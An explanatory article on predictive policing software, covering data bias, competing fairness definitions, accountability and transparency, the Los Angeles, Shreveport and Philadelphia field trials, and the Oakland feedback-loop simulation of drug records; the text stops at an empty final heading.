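# Predictive Policing Software: Fairness, Accountability and Transparency

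## What predictive policing software does and what is asked of it

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to estimate where crime is likely to occur next, or which people are likely to commit it or be victims of it. Police departments use the estimates to plan patrols and, in some programmes, to choose whom to visit at home or which cars to pull over. The standard definition, from the 2013 guide *Predictive Policing* by the American research institute RAND, is the use of statistical techniques to "identify likely targets for police intervention" and so prevent crime or solve past crimes. The estimates are probabilities, so a program can rate one block as riskier than the next for the coming shift, but it cannot establish that a burglary will happen there.

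Critics of these tools point to biased records, intrusion on privacy and secrecy about how the products work. Defenders answer that police have to decide where to patrol anyway, and that a tested forecast may be a better guide than habit.

### From hot spot maps to software

Crime clusters in a small number of places, and police departments were sending extra patrols to those places before they could buy software to find them. Criminologists call this practice hot spot policing. Analysts mapped incidents, looked for the densest clusters and perhaps drew a bar chart of the busiest hours, which takes little more than a spreadsheet and a basic mapping program.

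Forecasting software extends the method by estimating what recent crimes imply for the next few days or hours. According to RAND, the reasoning is that offenders tend to repeat what has worked for them, near the same place and at about the same time. One burglary therefore raises the risk of another close by, a pattern criminologists call the near-repeat effect. RAND's researchers thought the theory best fitted offences between strangers, such as burglary, robbery and theft. They thought it was a weaker fit for violence within relationships and for vice, which includes drug offences.

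The term "predictive policing" became common in the late 2000s. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 overview from a Washington think tank, William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on data-driven forecasting. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded seven agencies to develop models in 2009 and backed projects in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011. That year Los Angeles also began experimenting with PredPol, a place-based product that became one of the most widely used in the country and was renamed Geolitica in 2021.

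Nobody has a reliable count of the forces that use such tools in 2026, partly because vendors now sell forecasting inside larger products. *Fighting Pre-Crime* (Spitler, 2026) gives the example of Gotham, a data platform that Palantir has sold to police with assurances that it can pinpoint likely crime locations. In Britain, Amnesty International UK reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of police forces had used predictive systems. That was at least 33 forces, 32 of which had used geographic tools, according to Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech*. American figures are patchier. In a spring 2024 survey of Michigan local governments, CLOSUP's *Likelihood of using predictive policing tools*, 2% of respondents said their police already used predictive policing tools and 51% did not know. Axios' *What AI means for the future of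 policing* (2026) says AI increasingly influences where officers patrol and whom they stop, while the National Policing Institute thinks most agencies are adopting it cautiously.

### Places and people

RAND's researchers sorted the methods into four categories and found that nearly every software technique had an older counterpart that an analyst could do by hand.

| What the method predicts | Work by hand | What software adds |
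|---|---|---|
| Crimes: places and times at higher risk | Mapping past incidents and judging where they cluster | Hot spot, near-repeat and risk terrain models |
| Offenders: people at risk of offending | Adding up known risk factors | Models that turn risk factors into a percentage chance |
| Perpetrators' identities: who committed a past crime | Comparing case files and intelligence reports | Automated matching across large databases |
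| Victims: people or groups at risk of harm | Reviewing crime sites and domestic disturbance records | Searches and models that combine several databases |

The R Street Institute points out that matching suspects to past crimes is more an investigative aid than a forecast. The other methods are, in practice, either place-based or person-based. Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime is likely, usually by marking small areas on a map for one shift. Person-based prediction scores or lists individuals by their estimated risk of committing or suffering a crime. Victim prediction can take either form, since an analyst may be looking for a dangerous street or a person in danger.

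PredPol is the best-known place-based product. It uses the type, location and time of past crimes to mark 500-by-500-foot squares, called prediction boxes, for officers to patrol. Risk Terrain Modeling, which the criminologists Joel Caplan and Leslie Kennedy developed at Rutgers University, also uses physical and social features of a place that create opportunities for crime. Purves, Davis and Gilbert write in *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* that this difference affects how a department responds. If it knows only when and where to expect a theft, it will naturally send a patrol car, but if it also knows that poor street lighting is part of the problem, it can call the public works department.

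Person-based tools involve profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. One example is the London Gangs Matrix, a database the Metropolitan Police ran from 2011. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* describes how police coded each person in the database red, amber or green for the likelihood of gang violence, using police records, analysts' assessments and recommendations from partners such as social services. Before 2019, roughly 38% of the people on the matrix had a risk score of zero. Police were more than twice as likely to stop and search people on the matrix as other people, though this comparison does not show that being listed caused the stops.

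RAND judged that labelling areas appeared to raise fewer civil liberties problems than labelling people, because a marked area on a map affects anyone inside it during a shift, while a score applies to one person wherever they go.

### From a record to a patrol

The guide describes a cycle in which police collect data, analysts use the data to make a forecast, officers act on the forecast, and offenders respond in ways that change the data for the next round. Error or bias can enter at any step.

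Much of the trouble with predictive policing software starts with the crime records it uses. A *reported incident* is a crime that enters police files because a victim or witness reported it. When a family finds their home burgled and calls the police, the burglary is recorded whether or not officers patrol the area. A *discovered incident* enters the files because officers were there to observe it. Drug possession is the typical example, since nobody involved has a reason to call the police. It is recorded only where an officer stops someone and finds the drugs. Police records will therefore show different levels of drug crime in two neighbourhoods with the same drug use but different levels of patrol.

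This is why the choice of input matters. Arrests for drug and nuisance offences reflect officers' decisions about whom to investigate, and Purves and colleagues report that Los Angeles chose PredPol partly because it did not use arrest data. Some crime reports come from residents and others from officers looking for crime. Emergency calls come only from the public, which makes them an attractive substitute.

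Reported incidents are imperfect data, however. In Delhi, police map hot spots from emergency calls and police reports. *A review of predictive policing from the perspective of fairness*, by Alikhademi, Drobina and colleagues, describes how the researchers Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan found that some callers in temporary settlements there could not give an address. The classification of a crime also depended on the officer or call taker who heard about it. The timing of reports can mislead too. A spike in reported burglaries between seven and eight in the morning may only mean that shopkeepers open at that hour and discover break-ins from the night before.

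Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) describe a more serious defect, "dirty data", meaning records shaped by unlawful or corrupt policing. They studied jurisdictions with documented histories of such policing and concluded that forecasts there have a higher risk of being flawed or unlawful. Their evidence supports this risk more firmly than it shows an actual effect on forecasts. In one jurisdiction, for example, they infer from litigation that dirty data "was or could be used", but this does not establish how much it changed any particular forecast.

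The analyst then chooses which crimes to forecast, how many months of history to include, and how large an area to flag. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to the size of the area, because a forecaster could capture every robbery by marking the whole city as high-risk, and officers would learn nothing from it. A model with richer inputs can also reintroduce records that depend on where police patrol. When researchers applied Risk Terrain Modeling to shootings in New Jersey, the features they used included drug arrests and the addresses of known gang members, as well as retail businesses.

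*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a city where the police department told officers to patrol the highest-risk boxes every shift. Such an instruction doesn't specify what officers should do once they get there, and the criminologist Rachel Boba Santos has asked what an officer is supposed to do in a 500-by-500-foot area without further intelligence. One officer may park and be seen, another may talk to shopkeepers, and a third may start searching teenagers. Even a sound forecast can lead to a biased stop if officers choose whom to question by race.

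The software's effects also depend on when a department consults it. Purves and colleagues describe two approaches. A department can use the software first, to divide officers among whole neighbourhoods, or it can make that division separately and use the software only to pick blocks within each beat. They think the first approach is more likely to concentrate scrutiny on minority communities that have long had too much of it. The second avoids sending officers to an entire community because of an algorithm's output, but it doesn't remove any bias in how commanders divide officers.

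Crime data can become outdated because offenders may move, change their methods or be in custody. Patrols also generate new records. When these include incidents that officers discover on patrol, they can create a feedback loop in which forecasts direct patrols and the resulting records shape the next forecast.

### Three meanings of fair patrol

People who call a patrol plan unfair may have different complaints. An invented city illustrates the differences. Northside and Southside each have 10,000 residents and 100 prediction boxes. Last week's records show a burglary in 30 of Northside's boxes and 10 of Southside's, and the department has 40 hours of extra patrol to assign.

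*Equal patrol per resident* gives each district 20 hours. No district is singled out, but Northside gets a third as much patrol per burglary as Southside.

*Patrol in proportion to crime* gives Northside 30 hours and Southside 10. This rule is closest to the thinking behind hot spot policing. Its weakness is that a department can count only the crimes that are recorded. If Southside's residents had reported just half of their burglaries, the true figures would be 30 and 20, and the proportional split would be 24 hours to 16.

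*Equal forecast accuracy across groups* concerns the software's mistakes. Suppose now that the records are complete, and that the software flagged 36 boxes in Northside and 12 in Southside. Burglars struck in half of the flagged boxes in each district, 18 and 6, and the forecast caught 60% of burglaries in each. By both measures it was equally accurate. But 18 of the 70 Northside boxes without burglaries (about 26%) got a needless patrol, compared with 6 of 90 in Southside (about 7%), so households in Northside's quiet boxes were nearly four times as likely to be subject to one.

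Better programming would not close that gap, because the rates are bound together by arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of boxes with a burglary, *v* the share of flagged boxes where one occurs, and *c* the share of burglaries caught. Then

false alarm rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *c*.

If *p* differs between two districts but *v* and *c* are the same, the false alarm rates must differ unless there are no false alarms. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova concluded more generally that no tool can satisfy every statistical test of fairness at once, a conclusion Alikhademi and colleagues repeat. Someone therefore has to make a political judgement about which mistakes matter most.

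If most of Northside's residents are Black and most of Southside's are white, the extra false alarms also have a disparate impact, meaning they burden one group more heavily, whether or not anyone intended it. This can happen even if the software uses no data about race.

Residents often want police patrols, though the discussion so far treats them as a burden. Purves and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 61% of Black Americans wanted the police presence in their area to stay the same and 19% wanted officers to spend more time there. The same hour of patrol can protect one household and intrude on another, depending largely on what the officer does.

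### Who answers, and who gets to see

On accountability, Alikhademi and colleagues cite legal scholars who insist that police must remain answerable for decisions that software has influenced, and that everyone should know beforehand whether the department, the auditor or the developer is responsible when a system fails. Human oversight also requires that the person in charge actually be able to question, override or stop the use of a forecast.

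That person needs written limits to enforce on which crimes the tool may cover, which data it may use, and what officers may do with the output. A department can set these limits in an impact assessment, a written study of the tool's risks to rights that it makes before use and updates afterwards. It could use a test described in the review, from the researchers Martin Degeling and Bettina Berendt, which covers whether the tool works, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit is in proportion to the interests at stake. An auditor can then compare the limits with practice, unless a vendor keeps the auditor out by claiming trade secrecy.

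A department owes those limits and audits to the elected body that oversees it and to the residents that body represents. It owes a remedy to anyone harmed by a wrong record or score. Such remedies are scarce in the United States. Andrea Headley noted at an expert workshop that no legal mechanism existed for correcting errors in predictive policing or challenging its findings (National Academies, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches*, 2025).

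Transparency means disclosing the data, the method, the use and the results, and different people need different parts of this information. Residents need to know what kinds of records go in, what the police do with the forecasts and whether crime or complaints changed. Independent researchers need the code and the data to check the vendor's claims. An officer at a hot spot needs the reasons behind the rating, and RAND thought "the computer said so" was far from adequate. A person on a list needs to see the entry that put them there. A department has some reason to withhold tomorrow's forecasts, because burglars could use them to avoid patrols, but that reason hardly applies to last year's forecasts.

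Questions about fairness and accountability cannot be resolved without disclosure. In Maricopa County, Arizona, Richardson and colleagues found extensive evidence of unlawful policing, but too little public information about the predictive systems to assess how that policing had affected them.

### A forecast as one input among several

Most specialists, including many who favour the technology, say that it should complement ordinary police work. On this view, an analyst should compare the forecast with recent reports, officers' local knowledge and residents' complaints, discard results that make no sense, and recommend a response. Officers should treat the forecast as a reason to patrol an area, but not as evidence about anyone they find there.

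In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. An officer needs reasonable suspicion that a person is involved in crime to stop them briefly, and probable cause, a stronger standard, to arrest them. RAND's guide warned that predictive methods may not supply probable cause by themselves. It also noted that the Supreme Court has relaxed the standard for reasonable suspicion in "high-crime areas", and that what formally counts as one is an open question. If a prediction box counted as a high-crime area, everyone inside it could have less legal protection against being stopped.

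At the National Academies workshop, the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson argued that such predictions should not count towards reasonable suspicion or probable cause. This is stricter than the rule that a forecast must never by itself justify a stop, search or arrest, and there is a good argument for it. An officer who knows that software has labelled a man a "prolific offender" may read guilt into behaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed, although the label contains no information about what he is doing at that moment. A ban on relying on the label alone gives him little protection if the label can still decide the matter when added to other grounds.

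Early news reports highlighted two arrests in a parking garage that PredPol had marked as high-risk, as though the program had foreseen the crime. According to RAND, the software sent officers there because of recent car burglaries in the garage, which a crime analyst with a map might also have noticed.

Elizabeth Joh, another legal scholar at the workshop, wanted any such tool compared with the alternative, which is usually an officer's or commander's own discretion. That discretion is also biased, and a forecast may improve on it. But very few of the practitioners RAND interviewed for the 2013 guide had evaluated their predictions or the police work that followed from them.

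## Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia: field trials of what a forecast adds to patrol

Some departments published results. Police in Atlanta piloted PredPol in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones and rose in the zones without it, according to the R Street Institute, and the department bought the product for the whole city. It is impossible to tell from figures like these whether the forecasts reduced crime or whether something else that changed in the two zones did, such as the number of officers on the street.

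Extra patrol in high-crime places, or hot spots, seems to reduce crime with or without software. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which 80% of hot spot interventions reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. A forecast is therefore useful only if the same hours of patrol prevent more crime when software picks the places than when an analyst does. Police in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia worked with researchers on randomised trials, which assign the forecast by chance so that other differences should even out.

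### How PredPol rates a box

PredPol's formula comes from seismology, where an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks nearby for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, published the version used in Los Angeles. It gives every box on the map a rate:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

- *λ*(*t*) is the number of crimes per day that the model expects in the box at time *t*.
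- *μ* is the background rate, a constant that is high if the box has had a lot of crime over the past year.
- *tᵢ* is the time of an earlier crime in the same box, and Σ means that the formula adds one term for each such crime.
- *θ* is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off.
- *ω* is the speed at which the extra risk fades, so that 1/*ω* is the average delay before a follow-on crime.
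- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

In an invented example with *θ* = 0.2 and *ω* = 0.1 per day, the east box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year, and had burglaries two and ten days ago. The recent burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.2), or 0.016, and the older one adds 0.007, for a total of about 0.044. The west box has twice the background rate, 0.04, but no recent crime, so it ranks lower today. If the east box has no crime for a week, its rate drops to 0.032 and the west box overtakes it. Even today, the east box has only about a 4% chance of a crime in the next 24 hours.

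The records don't show which burglaries set off others, so the program starts with a guess at *μ*, *θ* and *ω* and uses it to divide each past crime between the background rate and earlier crimes. If a burglar struck the east box now, the program would attribute 46% of the crime to the background rate, 37% to the burglary two days earlier and 17% to the older one. It adds up these shares across all the crimes on file, calculates new values for *μ*, *θ* and *ω*, and repeats until the values settle. In Los Angeles it did this every morning at four, using the previous 365 days of records, and then marked the 20 boxes with the highest rates.

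The formula does not use residents' race or income. It also leaves out crimes in neighbouring boxes, so a burglary across the street does not raise a box's predicted risk if the street is the boundary.

### Software against analysts in Los Angeles

The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, at various times between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the software and a crime analyst separately placed 20 boxes for each shift. Foothill had one 24-hour shift, and the other divisions had two 12-hour shifts. Once both maps were finished, a random draw decided which one officers received. The maps looked identical apart from the position of the boxes, and the researchers did not tell officers, supervisors or commanders that there were two kinds of map.

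Officers had instructions to "get in the box" whenever they had time, and to use their own judgement about what to do there. They logged their arrival and departure on the car's computer. The researchers counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles over 510 days. These are mostly reported incidents, so extra patrols should not inflate the count much.

The software placed boxes better than the analysts did. On the days its map was in use, 4.2% of the target crimes took place inside its boxes, against 2.2% for the analysts' boxes on their days. Because patrols might scare burglars away, Mohler and colleagues also compared boxes that officers never saw. In Southwest, the software's unseen boxes contained 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%, while boxes placed at random would have contained 1%. The software's lead was smaller in a parallel test in Kent, England, where police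 patrolled neither map: 9.8% against 6.8% in Maidstone, and 6.8% against 4.0% in Sevenoaks. Still, more than 95% of the target crimes in Los Angeles took place outside the software's boxes.

Placing the boxes more accurately does not necessarily reduce crime, so to estimate the effect of patrol, the researchers compared days when officers spent many minutes in the boxes with days when they spent few. Every 1,000 minutes in the software's boxes was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol time, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, from about 58. This is the 7.4% reduction that PredPol's supporters often quote. The equivalent figure for the analysts' maps was 3.5%.

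The uncertainty in these estimates is too large to show that the software outperformed the analysts, even though its estimated effect is about twice as large. The estimate for the software is 0.98 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.43. For the analysts it is 0.47 fewer, with a standard error of 0.51. Only the software's effect is more than twice its standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but that does not show that the two effects differ from each other. The gap between them is 0.51, and if the two estimates are independent, its standard error is √(0.43² + 0.51²), or about 0.67. Chance would often produce a gap of that size between two equally good maps.

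Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), two of whom co-founded PredPol, later conceded in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the trial's precision was "insufficient to conclude" that the software had cut crime by more than the analysts had. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of programme ratings, nevertheless overstates the trial's finding by describing the difference between the software and the analysts' maps as statistically significant and rating the software "Promising".

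The 7.4% is also uncertain because the random draw decided which map officers carried, but not how long they spent in the boxes, which depended on how busy they were with calls. A day with a lot of crime probably also leaves officers less time for the boxes, and this alone could make patrol look as if it prevented crime. Comparing software days with analyst days avoids this problem but shows very little. Foothill recorded 346 target crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. If the software's true advantage were four percentage points, the expected difference would be only about 14 crimes, too few to stand out in totals of this size.

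Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three of their five co-authors sat on its board of advisers. They declared these ties in their article on the trial. The random draw and the hidden maps limit how far these ties could have biased the results, but not the choice of which comparison to emphasize. The city's inspector general later found too little usable data to say whether PredPol had reduced crime.

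### Arrests in the Los Angeles boxes

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to check whether the software changed whom police arrested. They compared arrests on software days with arrests on analyst days, adjusting for the smaller number of software days in North Hollywood.

Overall, the software made no detectable difference to the racial make-up of arrests across the divisions. In Southwest, for example, police arrested 1,818 Black, 811 Latino and 73 white people on software days, and 1,887, 843 and 110 on analyst days. Total arrests did not change significantly in any division.

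Officers made about twice as many arrests in the software's boxes as in the analysts', 326 against 169, probably because the software's boxes were in places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about equal in North Hollywood and Southwest. In Foothill they were lower in the software's boxes, at 8.5 per 100 reported crimes against 14.9 in the analysts'.

The racial shares of arrests inside the boxes did not differ significantly either, though this evidence is weaker. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the software's. The two sets of boxes had only 310 arrests between them, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Even if the shares were equal, people living on the marked blocks could face more arrests. Over the same number of days, police in Southwest arrested 71 Black people in the analyst's boxes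 and 158, about twice as many, in the software's. Because arrests across the division did not rise, this looks more like a change in where police made arrests than an increase in how many they made.

Few encounters with the police end in arrest, also. Brantingham and colleagues put contacts between Los Angeles officers and the public at about 1.5 million a year, of which 1.6% end in arrest. They had no data on stops, searches or brief detentions, but thought it improbable that these had risen while arrests stayed level. That seems too confident, since an officer who stops ten more teenagers and finds nothing adds ten stops and no arrests.

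The comparison also could not detect existing bias, because the same officers worked from both maps in the same divisions. If they arrested Black residents too readily throughout the trial, that bias would appear equally in both sets of arrest figures. The study can support only the conclusion that this software, fed with the times and places of burglaries and vehicle crime, did not noticeably worsen the racial pattern of arrests compared with analysts. The paper warns that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department feeds in arrests or discretionary offences instead. Two of its three authors had founded the company, which is a good reason to want outside work such as Jabri's 2023 study of arrests.

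### Forecasts against ordinary crime maps in Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a 29-week trial from June 2012, which RAND evaluated. They chose six districts, grouped them by crime level, and randomly assigned three to receive forecasts and three to use conventional maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for special patrols against property crime, so the trial directly tested whether a forecast beats an ordinary hot spot map.

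The department built its own model. For each square of 400 by 400 feet, the model estimated the probability of at least one property crime in the coming month. It used seven inputs:

- property crime in the past six months
- property crime in the past 14 days
- property crime in the same month a year earlier
- emergency calls about disorder
- vandalism
- juvenile arrests
- the presence of residents on probation or parole

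RAND answered worries about discrimination by pointing out, correctly, that the list has no demographic or socioeconomic factors. The list does include juvenile arrests, so the forecast still reflects past enforcement.

The model's probabilities were too high, and an officer who took them at face value would have badly overestimated the danger. A square counted as high-risk if the model gave it at least a 60% chance of a crime. When the department checked the model against the second half of 2011, a crime had occurred in only about 25% of the high-risk squares in a given month. These squares were still worse than average, so the ranking had some value.

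Compared with the same months of the previous year, property crime fell by about 40 offences per district where police used forecasts and by about 24 where they used ordinary maps. The difference of 16 offences had a standard error of about 54. RAND found no statistical evidence that the forecasts had reduced crime.

This is only weak evidence that forecasts are useless. With three districts in each group and about 50 property crimes a month in each district, the trial could have reliably detected only a very large fall in crime, of around 30%. The police also did not carry out the plan as written. The monthly meetings at which commanders were supposed to agree on tactics never took place. Overtime in the forecast districts fell from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to about 400 after that, as officers went on leave, fell ill or found better overtime elsewhere.

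In one command, which covered two of the three forecast districts, crime fell 35% relative to the comparison districts in the first four months. That command had also put in far more hours and assigned a dedicated sergeant. RAND could not tell whether the tactics, the hours or chance caused the drop, and it noted that crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much in earlier years.

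In the command with the early drop, officers stopped people for breaking local ordinances, including one against walking in the road where there is a pavement, and ran their names through police databases. They arrested those with serious records or outstanding warrants, and let others go with a warning and a request for information about burglaries. In the remaining district, officers questioned young people who were out of school and asked residents about drugs. Although the map they worked from covered places rather than people, officers in the three districts filed 786 cards recording such interviews over seven months, and the department had the cards typed up and passed around at roll call.

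Officers believed all this had improved relations with residents, some of whom began waving at patrol cars. RAND interviewed and held focus groups only with police, so it did not collect the views of the people they stopped.

The officers were less impressed by the maps. RAND's researchers saw officers look at a new map and remark that they already knew where the hot spots were. Most squares stayed on the map from one month to the next. The commander of the third district complained that a forecast covering a whole month was not specific enough, and that without a day and a time his officers were simply doing hot spot patrol.

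### What officers should do with a forecast: Philadelphia

The Philadelphia experiment took the existence of forecasting software for granted and asked how police should respond to it. Ratcliffe and colleagues worked with 20 police districts. Each day HunchLab, a commercial program that a local company had developed, marked three boxes of 500 by 500 feet per district. The researchers assigned five districts at random to each of four conditions:

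- In the *awareness* districts, officers heard about the boxes at roll call and paid attention to them when they could.
- In the *marked car* districts, officers also heard about the boxes, and a police car with uniformed officers did little except patrol them.
- In the *unmarked car* districts, the dedicated officers used an unmarked car and often wore plain clothes.
- In the *control* districts, police had no access to the software and worked as usual.

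The property crime phase ran for three months in the summer of 2015, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. After a new random assignment, the violent crime phase ran for three months that winter, from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. Researchers rode along on about 100 shifts and saw that officers could not stay inside a box only slightly larger than a city block, partly because of one-way streets, so they counted crime in the surrounding squares as well as in the boxes.

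| Condition | Property crime compared with control | Violent crime compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 11% higher | 56% higher |
| Unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |
| Marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For marked cars and property crime, the 95% interval ran from a fall of 73% to a rise of 78%. Ratcliffe and colleagues attributed this to the small number of crimes. The five control districts together had only 68 property crimes and 24 violent crimes in the counted areas during the relevant three months. A handful more or fewer robberies could reverse a violent crime result, and the researchers had no theory for why patrols would increase violence.

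They also found 40% fewer shifts with a property crime in the eight hours after the marked cars left, which would suggest that the deterrent lasted for a while and that burglars had not simply waited for the cars to go. This result was not statistically significant either, but it points in the same direction as the 31%, and it is plausible that a visible police car deters crime. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Ratcliffe said the headline figure amounted to three crimes prevented in three months across three patrolled boxes. A department would have to weigh that against the other work two officers and a car could have done for eight hours a day.

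The experiment cannot show how much the forecast contributed to even that small gain. The marked car districts got both a forecast and a dedicated car, while the control districts got neither. No district sent a dedicated car to places an analyst had picked. The awareness condition came closest to testing the forecast alone, because officers had the information but no extra resources. Property crime did not fall under that condition.

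The researchers also restricted the software in two ways that probably made it less effective, though nobody knows by how much. It had to mark three boxes in every district, even the quiet ones, and it varied its choices slightly at random because officers in another city had found it boring to return to the same place.

Unlike the Los Angeles team, the Philadelphia researchers had no financial stake in the product, although one of them was the deputy commissioner in charge of patrol. HunchLab, a privately owned system, could draw on census figures such as household income, rents and vacant homes as well as past crime. After its developer sold it to ShotSpotter in 2018, the log files showing which variables had mattered were no longer available, so the researchers could not say how much the forecasts had relied on neighbourhood poverty.

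### What the forecast adds to hot spot patrol

Newer research has not changed the overall findings much. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), by Youngsub Lee of University College London and his colleagues, reviewed 161 studies. It graded studies as strong only if they tested a method in the field, and put them in the top category if they also checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. Six studies qualified as strong. The other 155 mostly measured how well a model would have predicted past crimes, which does not show whether police could have prevented them.

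Even the six studies differ in their methods and targets. Besides Shreveport and Philadelphia, they include one that used emergency calls and officers' opinions to choose hot spots and another that targeted traffic crashes. In the most recent, Carter and colleagues (2021) ranked places by a "social harm" index that combined crime with drug overdoses. They reported a statistically significant fall of $38.60 in estimated harm for every 10.4 minutes of policing. The result is encouraging for patrol aimed at harm, though the dollar figure depends on the price the researchers put on each kind of harm. Lee told the National Academies workshop that forecasting could reduce crime, but that the evidence was not yet strong enough to offset the concerns about it.

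In the Los Angeles trial, the software moved its boxes much less than the analyst did. In Southwest, 97% of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there after 30 days, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. The analyst had been following the last few days of crime, while the software, which based its background rate on a year of records, kept returning to places where crime was consistently high. The constant background rate, *μ*, may well have contributed more to the forecasts than the aftershocks that made PredPol sound new.

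If that is right, a department could get much of the benefit from a map of the past year's crime. Mohler and colleagues cite tests on historical data in which statistical models beat standard hot spot maps, but their field trial did not test patrols guided by a one-year map. Their analysts' picks were a weak comparison, about as accurate as simple maps of the past seven days. At the workshop, Ratcliffe described a 2024 Swedish study in which combining several kinds of data improved predictions, but past crime alone still predicted crime well. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports a Pittsburgh experiment that tested patrols at both long-standing and short-lived hot spots.

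A fair test would give two groups of officers the same hours and tactics and vary only the map. RAND recommended roughly this after Shreveport. The test would also have to be much larger than any of the three trials, since a few extra percentage points of crime reduction are hard to detect in places that go most days without a crime.

Until someone runs that trial, the case for the software rests mainly on convenience. The Los Angeles analysts spent one and a half to two hours a day placing boxes that the program placed automatically and about twice as accurately. RAND thought that maps might help officers who were new to an area. These benefits matter to a department with too few analysts, but they are a reason to buy a cheap, simple tool and hardly justify one whose workings are secret. The steadiness that makes the forecasts accurate also sends extra police, and whatever stops come with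 them, to the same few blocks for months at a time.

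## The Oakland simulation: how patrol records distort the next forecast

A forecast that keeps sending officers to the same blocks can create a feedback loop, because the incidents they discover there go into the next forecast. Researchers have studied such loops mostly in simulations, because no city has a complete list of its crimes to compare with police records.

### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the best-known of these simulations in *To predict and serve?*, using police records from Oakland, California. Both worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that uses statistics to study human rights violations. They chose drug offences because researchers can estimate drug use without relying on the police. In the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, researchers question a representative sample of Americans, who have less to fear from admitting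 drug use to a health researcher than to an officer.

The survey shows how drug use varies between demographic groups. Lum and Isaac combined it with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city. This let them estimate how many drug users lived in each square of 150 by 150 metres, roughly the size of a prediction box.

By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland and varied mainly with population density. But in the police records for 2010, drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside the clusters.

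Lum and Isaac then ran a published version of PredPol's algorithm on the city's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly flagged the squares where police had already recorded the most drug crime. Patrols following these forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at one and a half times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

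This part of the simulation involves no feedback, since the program only repeats the pattern in the records it gets. To test for a feedback loop, the researchers assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime in flagged squares, added those crimes to the records and let the program use them in later forecasts. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the gap between the predicted crime rate in flagged squares and the rate elsewhere kept widening. Because the 20% is an assumption, the result doesn't show how strong the loop would be in a real department.

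Oakland's police were not using PredPol, though the city's mayor had repeatedly sought more than $150,000 to buy it, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, notes that the study did not use actual PredPol predictions.

### PredPol's reply

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company did not forecast drug crime. He said it used reports of offences such as assault, robbery and car theft because drug laws can be "selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". In giving this reason, he conceded that a forecast based on drug records would be biased.

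The researchers answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that they had chosen drug crime because they could check it against a survey, and that their argument applied to any crime that police record unevenly. In his dissertation, *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) added that journalists had found an email to the San Francisco police in which a lobbyist pitching PredPol listed drug crime among the offences it could predict. The National Institute of Justice also included drug crimes in a $1.2 million forecasting competition.

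These are good reasons to worry about drug forecasts, but they don't show that PredPol's ordinary forecasts of burglary and car theft had the same defect. That would require evidence that records of those crimes are badly skewed too. HRDAG argued that they probably are, since anyone who disagrees must believe that police know about crime equally well everywhere yet make arrests only in poor and minority areas. This overlooks the fact that police learn of most burglaries from reports but discover most drug crimes themselves.

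Other critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor guide to where drug crimes happen. HRDAG replied that most drug use takes place indoors, often to avoid the police, and that about 65% of the Oakland incidents involved possession. The objection is still partly valid for the remaining 35%, which include dealing. Some of the gap between the two maps may come from street markets that a survey of users would place elsewhere. But that effect would have to be very large to explain a 200-fold difference, and the test with 20% more crime does not depend on the survey.

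Lum and Isaac also acknowledged that human analysts had often used the same records, with unequal results. Their simulation cannot show that software is worse than a commander using a map. They objected that software makes an old bias look scientific and makes it harder to hold a police chief responsible for the decision.

### One officer, two areas and an urn

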